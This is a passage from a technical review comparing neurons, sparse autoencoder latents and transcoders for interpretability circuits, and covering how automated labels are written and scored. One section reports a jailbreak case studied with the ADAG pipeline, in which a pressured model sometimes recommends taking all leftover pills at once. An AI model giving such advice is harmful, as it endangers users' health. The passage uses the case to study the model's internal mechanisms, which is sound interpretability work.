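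The circuit generalised beyond the templates that Yao and colleagues used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. But they built it partly by hand, starting with neurons that RelP had ranked highly, adding a few found by another method, and removing three that made little difference. They call RelP a source of hypotheses that need causal tests. They didn't compare the circuit with one made of latents.

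Yao and colleagues also followed agreement through training, in Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. The models learned the task within the first 2% of training. After that, the number of neurons needed at the subject generally fell, while accuracy hardly changed. Circuit size therefore depends on how long a model has trained as well as on the task. Neurons are convenient for studying training because they exist at every stage, whereas SAEs would have to be retrained or adapted as the model changes.

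Shabalin and Piotrowski applied attribution outside grammar, to the distressed replies that Gemma 3 27B often produces when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. They used attribution scores and an automatic check of what each neuron responds to to select 41 neurons related to distress, then multiplied these neurons' output weights by −4. The share of conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. This shows that neurons found by attribution can affect complex behaviour, but it doesn't show that latents would have done worse.

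A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Marks and colleagues had the same problem with latents. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, they settled for one with 86 units and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### Transcoders as an alternative

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs but not with transcoders, which many researchers prefer for circuits. Connecting an earlier latent to a latent in an SAE on the MLP's output requires taking a gradient through the real MLP, and that gradient changes with every input.

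A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the connection is simpler. Suppose an earlier transcoder latent has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and a later one reads from the direction $e_j$. Leaving out normalisation and any route through attention, the earlier latent contributes

$$f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

to the later one's input. Only $f_i$ depends on the text, and one can read the rest from the weights. Neurons share this advantage because their input and output weights are fixed too, although a neuron in a gated MLP reads from two directions instead of one.

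Transcoders don't seem to reconstruct MLP outputs any worse than SAEs do. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two in an image generation model. At the same L0, the transcoders did about as well or slightly better in all six comparisons. The result may not transfer to language models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski came closest to a direct test against neurons. They compared replacement scores, which measure how much of the input's influence on the output passes through the chosen units rather than through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, while TopK transcoders did not. This result differs from the tie on agreement, but the test was also different, since it used 30 varied passages and did not ablate any units. Neurons may be enough for a simple grammatical choice and still leave out more of the computation behind an ordinary prediction.

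Addition in Llama 3.1 8B allows a rough comparison of circuit size. Researchers had already traced this task to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same criterion to select 87 latents from a transcoder with 131,072. Ablating the 28 neurons reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%, while removing the contributions of the 87 latents reduced it to 30.6%. The neurons thus had a slightly larger effect with about a third as many units. However, nobody tried to find the smallest possible set of latents, so fewer might have been enough.

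Of the 87 latents, 63 resemble one of the 28 neurons and the other 24 do so only weakly. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider these 24 latents artefacts of training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 neuron-like latents left accuracy at 75.2%, while removing all 87 left it at 30.6%. The 24 therefore seem to matter once the other 63 are gone, which is the kind of backup that completeness is supposed to reveal.

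This overlap between neurons and latents is common in circuits. For nearly every transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, at least 40% of the latents in the last third of a circuit's layers closely matched a single neuron. A neuron circuit and a transcoder circuit may therefore contain many of the same units in those layers. In the first third, the share never exceeded 33%, so the choice between neurons and latents matters more there.

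It is less clear whether the remaining latents reflect the model's own computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input and compared this with the transcoder's response. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The neuron-like latents alone also reached 0.3, but the others alone reached only 0.05. In late layers, the strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder. Attribution scores that pass through a transcoder depend on these responses, so a transcoder could predict the MLP's output well and still give misleading scores to the units before it. The researchers considered only small changes, though, and a transcoder might match the model better under larger interventions.

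They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In TopK transcoders with about 32,000 latents, 9,800 latents appeared in both versions, and 7,600 of these were neuron-like. With a million latents, 22,000 appeared in both, and a little under half were neuron-like. JumpReLU transcoders, the type used in Gemma Scope, set a latent to zero below a learned threshold. In these, about 67,000 of 262,000 latents appeared in both versions, but at most 13,000 of those were neuron-like. Many latents that don't match any neuron are therefore reproducible, but the paper doesn't establish what they represent.

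The starting weights can also change the dictionary without making it worse. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder directions near those of neurons, the share of latents with at least moderate similarity to a neuron's input direction rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same training loss faster. Very different sets of units can therefore reconstruct well, so good reconstruction isn't evidence of which set the model uses.

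Even so, transcoders can separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and all three also respond to unrelated things. A transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. One such latent is easier for someone reading the circuit to understand than three polysemantic neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure how much the model itself represents such a feature, because the separate "red" unit exists only in the transcoder.

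## Scoring written labels against activations

A circuit of 200 units helps a reader only if the units have accurate labels. Automated interpretability, or auto-interp, is the usual way to write and check labels at scale. One language model writes a label from texts that activate the unit, and another uses the label to predict the unit's activity on other texts. The method was first used on neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's labels for every neuron in GPT-2, along with their scores.

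### Fourteen texts per latent

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues test 1,000 latents per SAE, leaving out dead ones that never activate. The procedure is:

1. Run the model and the SAE on 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128 tokens, and record each latent's activations.
2. Show GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, some texts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked. Some are the strongest examples, and others come from a random draw that favours higher activations. The model writes a short label.
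3. Give a judge, again GPT-4o mini, the label and 14 unmarked texts in random order. Two are among the strongest examples, two come from the weighted draw and ten are random. The judge picks the texts it expects to activate the latent.
4. Calculate the share of the 14 texts that the judge got right, and average this over the latents.

If none of the ten random texts activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets 10 of 14 right, a score of 0.71. The baseline is therefore 0.71, rather than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

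Because most of the texts are inactive, the score also punishes broad labels more than narrow ones:

| Judge's answers | Active texts found (of 4) | Random texts wrongly picked (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "inactive" | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| With a label that is too broad | 4 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| With a label that is too narrow | 2 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

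The balanced score averages the share of active texts that the judge finds and the share of inactive texts that it correctly leaves out. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents and their labels, uses it for a related test. The two labels are equally informative by this measure. The broad label is worse than no label when scored by accuracy, while the narrow one has high accuracy despite missing half of the active texts. A label that covers only one of a neuron's several meanings could therefore still get a respectable accuracy.

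The baseline of 0.71 also depends on how often the unit is active. If a latent were active on one token in 1,000, spread evenly over all text, about 12% of random 128-token texts would contain an active token, and always answering "inactive" would score only about 0.63. The problem is much bigger for a full neuron basis, because almost every text contains some token on which a given neuron is positive. Without a threshold, the right answer would be "active" for nearly all 14 texts, and a label that fits any text would score close to 1. A test of neurons therefore needs a rule for when a neuron counts as active, such as the truncation that Ye and colleagues used.

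### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

SAEBench uses a detection score, in which the judge decides only whether a text activates the unit anywhere. In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the unit is active on those tokens. Neuronpedia's version of fuzzing samples active texts from the unit's whole activation range and highlights random tokens in the inactive texts. In simulation, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, a model predicts the unit's activation on every token, usually as a number from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

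The same label can score well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a unit labeled "legal documents" might be active only on the word "plaintiff". Suppose there are ten texts of 100 tokens each, two of them legal, and the unit is active on five tokens in each legal text. The label gets a perfect detection score because it picks out exactly the two texts where the unit is active. A simulator that predicts activity on every token the label covers would mark all 200 legal tokens as active. Only 10 of them are, so the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.20.

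A unit that is active on commas after place names might be labeled "commas". This label would score poorly on detection, because nearly every text contains a comma and the judge would mark almost every text as active. It would score well on fuzzing, because the highlighted tokens in active texts are always commas and random highlights rarely are. Since scoring methods can disagree this much about the same label, a detection score from one paper can't be compared with a simulation score from another.

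Researchers moved away from simulation mainly because of its cost. According to the research group EleutherAI, labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

### SAEs against neurons on Gemma Scope

Karvonen and colleagues ran their detection test on the public Gemma Scope SAEs and on MLP neurons, PCA components and residual channels. The SAEs scored consistently and significantly higher than the other three. The paper shows the scores only in a chart without printed values, so it's hard to say exactly how large the lead is.

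This result is more relevant than most of the SAEBench baselines because it includes neurons in the strict sense. Also, unlike sparse probing, auto-interp tests a sample of units instead of searching for the best one, so a dictionary of 16,000 latents has no advantage over 9,216 neurons from its size alone.

The test appears to have used the same labelling model, judge and mix of texts for every basis. But the paper doesn't mention matching L0, and it doesn't explain what counted as active for a neuron or how negative activations were handled. These choices could affect the scores a lot. If the test ignored negative values, it left out half of what a gated neuron does. If it used absolute values, one label had to cover both positive and negative activations, which may have nothing in common. Lower L0 also tends to raise auto-interp scores among SAEs, so part of the lead may come from comparing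 a sparse basis with a dense one. Ye and colleagues' finding that truncation raises the neurons' scores is consistent with this.

Sparsity is probably not the whole explanation, though. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the kind of detection score that SAEBench uses, found latents much more interpretable than neurons, even when it counted only the most active neurons on each token.

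The metric is less useful for detecting smaller differences. Karvonen and colleagues note that auto-interp has not reliably distinguished one SAE design from another. In their own tests, SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored only slightly lower than those trained on the real model.

### Transluce's neuron labels

Neuron labels can be much better than those GPT-4o mini writes in a single attempt. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce labelled every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. One neuron activates negatively on the Pacific Northwest and positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". The two sides are related, but a label for only one of them would be wrong about the other.

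For each side, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini writes 25 candidate labels, each from a different selection of 10 to 20 strongly activating texts. A simulator then scores every candidate on 25 held-out texts, 20 of them strongly activating and 5 random, and the best one becomes the label. (Arora and colleagues, who use these labels to read their circuits, describe them as the best of 20.)

Choosing among candidates can make a large difference. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates from the labelling model got these scores:

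| Candidate label (shortened) | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, such as "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The average is 0.25. With only one candidate, this neuron would probably have looked uninterpretable, even though it has a simple pattern that the same model could find.

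Choi and colleagues found that the average score follows a power law in the number of candidate labels, with most of the gain coming early. After they fine-tuned the labelling model on winning labels, 50 candidates from it did as well as about 150 from the original model. Marking active tokens within the text of the prompt worked better than listing each token with its activation. Asking the model to reason step by step made the labels worse.

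A human expert also labeled 100 random neurons and could revise each label after seeing its score. On these neurons, the machine's labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55.

These scores come from a simulator that Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned on similar machine-written labels, so they repeated the comparison with an ordinary prompted model. The machine's labels still did better, but the averages fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert. Changing only the simulator lowered the machine's average by 0.23, almost four times the original difference between the machine and the expert. OpenAI's average for GPT-2 was 0.15, but the two projects differ in too many ways to credit the whole improvement to better labels.

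The scores are also a poor test of how well a label fits weaker activations, because the labelling model is given only the strongest examples and most of the held-out texts are strong examples too. Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that are also active on texts with no biblical content. A label like "references to the Bible" could score well and still be wrong for much of such a neuron's activity. A high score also doesn't show that the label describes the neuron's effect on the output.

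### How much of the gap comes from the labelling method?

The two projects differ in nearly every part of the procedure:

| | Karvonen and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate labels per unit | 1 | 25 |
| Held-out texts | 4 chosen for their activation, 10 random | 20 strongest, 5 random |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
| Prediction | active or not, for each text | strength, for each token |
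| Score | accuracy | correlation |

Choi and colleagues tested no latents, so their score of 0.61 doesn't show that neurons now match latents. Their labeling method would also work on latents and might raise latents' scores just as much. Settling this would require labeling both kinds of unit with both methods and scoring all the labels with one judge.

Neurons probably have more to gain than latents from better labelling. If a latent responds to one obvious thing, the first label is likely to be good, and another 24 candidates can't add much. A polysemantic neuron's strongest examples are more varied, so the first label is more likely to miss the pattern. But choosing among candidates can't help if a neuron has several unrelated meanings that don't fit in a short label. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's activating texts into groups and writes a label for each group. This gives better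 descriptions, but a reader then has to work out which label applies in a given text, a step that latents ideally avoid because their meanings are already separated.

The choice of test texts also affects the gap between neurons and latents. Transluce's test concentrates on the strongest activations, where neurons came closest to latents in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison. A test of labels used to read circuits should include moderate activations, because Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour depended on neurons whose activations were below their top range.

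Researchers studying neurons can afford to spend more on each label because they have fewer units to label. Transluce's labels cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $21,000 for the whole model. Gemma Scope contains tens of millions of latents, and labeling each 10 million at the same price would cost $460,000.

Choices about how to label and score units can affect scores more than differences between the units do. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied four parts of the labelling and scoring process on two models and used four kinds of score, including detection, fuzzing and simulation. They concluded that these choices account for most of the variation in scores. This is a serious problem for comparing scores across papers. It matters less for the Gemma Scope comparison, which used the same process for all its scores, although a process designed for sparse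 units may still suit latents better than neurons.

So the labelling method could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it, because latents also scored higher in the blind human ratings by Bricken and colleagues, which didn't depend on machine-written labels.

### Finding the intruder

A more direct way to remove labels from the comparison is to show a judge only the texts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that a unit is interpretable if people can tell its active texts from inactive ones, even if they can't put the pattern into words. In their main test, the judge sees five short texts with some tokens highlighted. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, and the judge has to find the fifth, the intruder, which doesn't activate it at all. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

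Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2, a small open model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time with texts from the top tenth of activations. About one latent in seven scored under 30%, which is little better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although it tended to find them less interpretable. This agreement suggests the model wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

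A variation tests whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. Llama 3.1 70B sees five texts that all activate the latent and must pick out the one that comes from a different tenth of the latent's activation range. If strength made no difference to meaning, the model should have been right about 20% of the time. It was right 51% of the time when the odd text was among the weakest activations and the rest were among the strongest, but only 13% of the time in the reverse case. Many latents therefore seem to respond to somewhat different things at low and high activation, a problem usually associated with neurons.

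Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper test with a small embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts have similar vectors. For a new text $q$, one computes

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(q, e_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(q, e_i^{-})$$

where $e_i^{+}$ are the vectors of texts that activate the latent and $e_i^{-}$ those of texts that don't. If the active texts have something in common, $\Delta$ should be higher for a new active text than for an inactive one. The test worked poorly. Its AUC was close to chance except for the strongest activations, where it reached 0.64 to 0.70, and its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. The likely reason is that the embedding reflects the overall topic of a text, while a latent may be active on a single word.

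Both tests could run on neurons, given a threshold for "inactive", but Paulo and Belrose used only SAEs.

### Contrasting stories

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) doesn't use a judge. The benchmark has 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, all of which GPT-4.1 wrote. The two stories in a pair present opposite versions of the subject. For "computer", one story describes an immensely powerful machine and the other describes a device that can't add two numbers.

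Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the average latent activations over each story, and $\bar{V}$ the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs. Apart from some rescaling, the scores are

$$C = \max_i \big|V_{1,i} - V_{2,i}\big|, \qquad I = \max_i \big|V_{1,i} + V_{2,i} - \bar{V}_i\big|$$

$C$ is high if some latent activates very differently on the two stories, and $I$ is high if some latent activates unusually strongly or weakly on the subject. The final score is $C + I - 0.25\,S$, where $S$ is higher for SAEs with more active latents.

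In 77% of comparisons between two SAEs, compared with 50% expected by chance, this score and SAEBench's auto-interp score ranked the same one higher. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.71. Without the sparsity penalty, agreement was 70% and the correlation was 0.55. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 to maximise agreement with SAEBench, so the 77% is probably somewhat inflated.

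The score may also be a poor measure of interpretability. Each maximum depends on a single latent, which might be responding to the gloomy tone of the second story, and the method doesn't test whether a person could understand that latent. Wider SAEs scored higher, but they also have more latents to take the maximum over. Gulko and colleagues didn't test neurons, and the formula would be unfair to neurons because a full neuron basis would get a large sparsity penalty no matter what its neurons respond to.

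### Latents against raw dimensions in a retrieval model

One label-free test compares latents with a model's own coordinates. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) studied SimLM, a search model that turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. They trained SAEs on these vectors and gave GPT-4.1 mini an intruder test, in which it had to pick out the one passage that didn't activate a latent from a set of ten. The other nine were the passages that activated the latent most strongly. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

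The accuracy was 0.86 with 32 active latents per passage and fell steadily to 0.76 as that number rose to 128. The 768 raw dimensions scored 0.46 in the same test. No one wrote labels for either kind of unit, so labelling can't explain this gap.

But the raw dimensions aren't neurons in the strict sense. As Park and colleagues point out, rotating all the vectors would leave the similarities between them unchanged, so the individual dimensions have no special role. They are closer to residual channels, which had already done badly in other tests. If anything, 0.46 is surprisingly high for such dimensions. The result also covers only the strongest activations. The same test on MLP neurons, with texts from each neuron's whole activation range, would be much better evidence of whether latents are easier to understand.

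## Whether the labels of top-ranked units are consistent and informative

Auto-interp scores average over many units, but someone reading a circuit looks mainly at the few units that attribution ranks highest. If those have misleading labels, a good average doesn't help. Four checks are useful for them:

1. The label fits weak activations as well as strong ones. Labelling models often see only the strongest examples, while a unit in a circuit may be active at a moderate level.
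2. A second labelling agrees. Another person or model who looks at the same unit should describe the same pattern.
3. The label predicts what changing the unit does. Suppressing a "Texas" unit should make the model answer as if the state were a different one, and not just make its answers worse.
4. The label is more than the name of a token. A reader can already see the word "secretaries" in the prompt, so a unit labelled "secretaries" adds little. "Plural subjects" would explain why the next word is "have".

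Some units really do respond to a single token, so a label that only names a token may still be correct.

### The neurons behind "The secretaries near the cars have"

Arora and colleagues looked up Transluce's labels, one for each sign, for a circuit of 500 neurons that handles sentences like this one. For five important neurons, the researchers also read the strongest examples themselves. Three of them are below, where L19/N12056 means neuron 12056 in layer 19:

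| Neuron | Sign | Automatic label (shortened) | Hand reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L19/N12056, ranked first at "secretaries" | + | the token "podem" | plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese, though less clearly |
| | − | direct references to objects or concepts | plural subjects in English |
| L17/N4140, ranked second at "secretaries" | + | words indicating qualities or categories | plural nouns in several languages |
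| | − | the plural suffix "-ink" | none given |
| L30/N13476, ranked third at "cars" | + | specific names | the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" |
| | − | a word associated with actions | plural verbs and nouns in languages other than English |

The positive side of L19/N12056 is labeled "Podem", Portuguese for "they can". This label isn't exactly wrong, but it gives one example instead of describing the pattern.

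The negative side matters more here because English plural subjects appeared there in the hand reading. The label for that side, "direct references to objects or concepts", fits "secretary" as well as "secretaries". But the attribution score compares these two words, so a neuron that responded to objects in general would score near zero. The label "plural subjects" can therefore explain why the neuron ranked first, but this one can't.

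Other labels have the same problem. The paper lists 14 neurons at the noun, with 28 labels in total. Only one label contains the word "plural" in its printed part, and it belongs to the negative side of L17/N4140, while the hand reading found plural nouns on the positive side. Labels close to the verb are better and include third-person plural pronouns such as "they", references to singular entities, and activation after plural nouns.

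The hand readings have weaknesses too. The researchers knew that the task was about grammatical number, which makes it easier to see number in the examples. Like Transluce's labelling model, they relied on the examples with the strongest activations, so neither set of labels was checked against weak ones. In the agreement experiments they ablated neurons in large sets, so the results don't show what changing L19/N12056 alone would do.

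A label can also describe ordinary text well and still miss what the neuron does in a particular task. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems with numbers up to 99 and found, for every digit, at least one neuron whose attribution score depends on whether the answer ends in that digit. The best neuron for answers ending in 1 separated them from all other answers with an AUC of 0.999, but its label is about the conjunction "and" before lists. A neuron for answers ending in 7 has a label about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents, which at least contains the right digit. Another neuron, active when the tens digit is 6, has a label that mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s, but someone who found that label in an addition circuit would probably dismiss it as noise.

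### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An earlier study, which used a type of transcoder, found that Claude first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could see the same steps in Llama's neurons.

Attribution gave high scores to 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand because their labels were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that match categories from the earlier study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some neurons fit their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron has a label about words ending in "un".

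They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen number. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

The researchers also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079, individually. The label for its negative side is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on a set of 50 similar questions. In most of the questions, this could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas, as one would expect if the neuron leads the model to name a capital.

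The hand selection matters a lot for judging how informative labels usually are. The researchers chose the 23 neurons, which make up 9% of the circuit, for their good labels, so we learn nothing about the labels of the other 234. They also took their categories from the earlier study, so they already knew what to look for. Before the selection, they had removed 12 neurons that are active in every dataset and at many token positions.

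The steering results are better evidence, since good labels don't guarantee that a neuron has any effect. But all 257 neurons had high attribution scores, so changing almost any group of them might change the answer. The paper doesn't compare the six groups with groups of the same size from the other 234 neurons. The researchers also picked one multiplier per group from a range of −4 to 4. The results are still fairly convincing because the model switched to the capital of another state, which a damaged model would be unlikely to do.

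### Labelling groups of neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand selection with an automatic pipeline that labels neurons by what they do in the task at hand, instead of by the examples in general text that activate them most strongly. For each neuron in a circuit, ADAG estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation (input attributions) and how much the neuron added to the logit of each likely next token (output contributions).

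One reason is that the text right around a token often doesn't explain a neuron's activation. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers.

ADAG then groups neurons that have similar lists. Let $a$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input attributions and $b$ that of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the two neurons on a prompt is the harmonic mean

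$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If two neurons respond to the same words but promote different answers, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ for example, then $s$ is only 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. This keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same group. ADAG then generates up to 20 candidate labels for each group's inputs and for its outputs, and keeps those whose predictions correlate best with the actual values, much as Transluce did for single neurons.

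For a human comparison, an expert labelled eight hand-made groups from the Texas circuit using the same information. On inputs, the expert's labels scored 0.779 on average and the automatic ones 0.774. On outputs, the expert's scored 0.648 and the automatic ones 0.812. The automatic labels had an advantage, because ADAG chose the best of 20 by the same kind of score that the comparison used. Similar scores also don't mean that the two sets of labels agree, since different descriptions can predict the numbers equally well. On inputs to the "say Austin" group, the expert's label scored 0.665 and the automatic one 0.437, so the descriptions probably differed for at least that group.

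When run on the whole set of capital questions, ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 groups. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives Austin a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group "capital city first token" to zero changed the answer to Texas, at 93.4%. Removing the group "Dallas Texas" lowered Austin to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. Both effects fit the labels, and nobody selected the neurons by hand. For most groups, however, ablation had little effect on the top answers. Other neurons may compensate for them, but either way these ablations don't confirm the groups' labels.

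The pipeline did less well at predicting effects in a second test, on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give answers it should refuse. A user who has five pills left over and is in a rush complains about "ridiculous" advice, and the model sometimes recommends taking all the pills at once. In 50 unsteered replies, 28% gave harmful advice. ADAG sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and the paper reports what happened to the share of harmful replies when the researchers set five of these groups to zero or doubled their activations:

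| Label of the group | Set to zero | Doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

Removing the first group made harmful replies much more common, as its label suggests. Removing "medication safety deflection" should also have made them more common, but it eliminated them. Harmful replies doubled when "unsafe pill advice framing" was removed, although its label suggests they should have become less common.

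Across 150 variants of the prompt, the attribution scores of these two groups did correlate with harmful replies in the direction the labels suggest (−0.57 for "medication safety deflection" and +0.24 for "unsafe pill advice framing"). So a label can fit the correlations but imply the opposite of an intervention's actual effect. The strong effects show that the labels are still useful for finding groups to test, but one has to intervene on a group to learn its effect.

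### Human ratings of top-ranked latents

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable units were on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters saw each unit's strongest tokens, some example texts, and the tokens whose probability changed most when the unit was ablated. Some units came from a random draw, and others were the 30 with the highest attribution scores on one of two tasks:

| Units | "Neurons" | SAE latents |
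| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for subject-verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for professions in biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Latents scored higher than "neurons" throughout. Top-ranked latents also scored higher than random ones, while top-ranked "neurons" scored almost the same as random ones. But as in the paper's circuit experiments, these "neurons" aren't neurons in the strict sense, so the ratings don't show how Arora and colleagues' top neurons would compare.

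The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, recruited from a Slack channel, so they probably had more practice than most people. They tended to describe topics, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammar, such as "plural nouns". This could partly explain why the agreement latents scored lower than the biography latents. Transluce's labels for the agreement neurons have a similar weakness.

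Marks and colleagues also tested whether a description predicts what a latent does, which high ratings alone don't show. As in SCR, they started with a profession classifier trained on biographies in which gender gave the profession away. A person inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and judged which ones were about gender instead of profession, and the researchers ablated those. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. The rate at which its answers matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

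They couldn't run the same test on neurons because they couldn't tell from the examples what the neurons responded to. Instead, they selected neurons by their measured effect on gender predictions, which required the balanced data that the method is meant to work without. Accuracy at predicting professions reached only 75.5%.

This is good evidence that descriptions of latents can predict the effect of ablating them. Many of the latents in this circuit detect words like "he" or female names, so their labels do little more than name tokens. Such labels were enough for removing gender, but they would explain less about a longer chain of reasoning.

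### Auto-interp scores and steering

If labels describe what latents do, SAEs with higher auto-interp scores should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs for three models, covering five architectures and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's auto-interp score. To measure steering, they added a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model answered an instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the latent's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so fluent text without the concept scores zero.

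The two scores were only weakly related. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, was 0.298. The SAE with the higher auto-interp score was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with $\tau = 0.54$ at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520, $\tau$ was −0.22, which is not significantly different from zero.

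Not every latent is suitable for steering, so Wang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose them. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{amplified}} - C_k^{\text{original}}, \qquad C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens. Choosing latents with a large change in either direction improved steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, the relationship with auto-interp scores disappeared ($\tau$ close to 0).

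This is plausibly because auto-interp only tests whether a label predicts when a latent activates, while steering depends on how the latent's decoder direction affects later layers. The study doesn't include neurons, and it compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't settle whether latents with more accurate labels are better for steering than others in the same SAE.

### Latents that miss what their label covers

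A latent may also fail to activate on text that its label describes. Auto-interp tests rarely reveal this, because they test the label on texts already known to activate the latent and on random texts, which seldom fit a narrow label.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often a latent is active on newly generated text that resembles its activating examples. Most latents responded reliably. But of 1,347 latents with an auto-interp score of at least 0.9, 82 (about one in 16) responded to half or less of the new texts, and 23 of those to a fifth or less. Spot checks found that the new texts did resemble the originals, so these well-labelled latents missed text they should have responded to.

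Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the problem is larger for rare latents in TopK SAEs. They paraphrased texts and measured how often a latent active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. In SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, latents active on at least half of all activation vectors almost always stayed active. For latents active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors, the rate was 65% in a small SAE and 59% in one four times as wide with a higher $k$ (latents kept per token).

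Changing width alone made little difference. Raising $k$ alone from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare latents from 65% to 50%, even though it improved reconstruction.

This happens because a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ latents with the highest scores active. Suppose $k = 2$ and three latents have scores of 5.00, 1.02 and 1.01. The first two are active. If a paraphrase lowers the second score to 1.00, the third latent replaces the second, although the text means the same and the scores have barely changed. With a larger $k$, the cutoff is further down the ranking, where many latents have nearly equal scores. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

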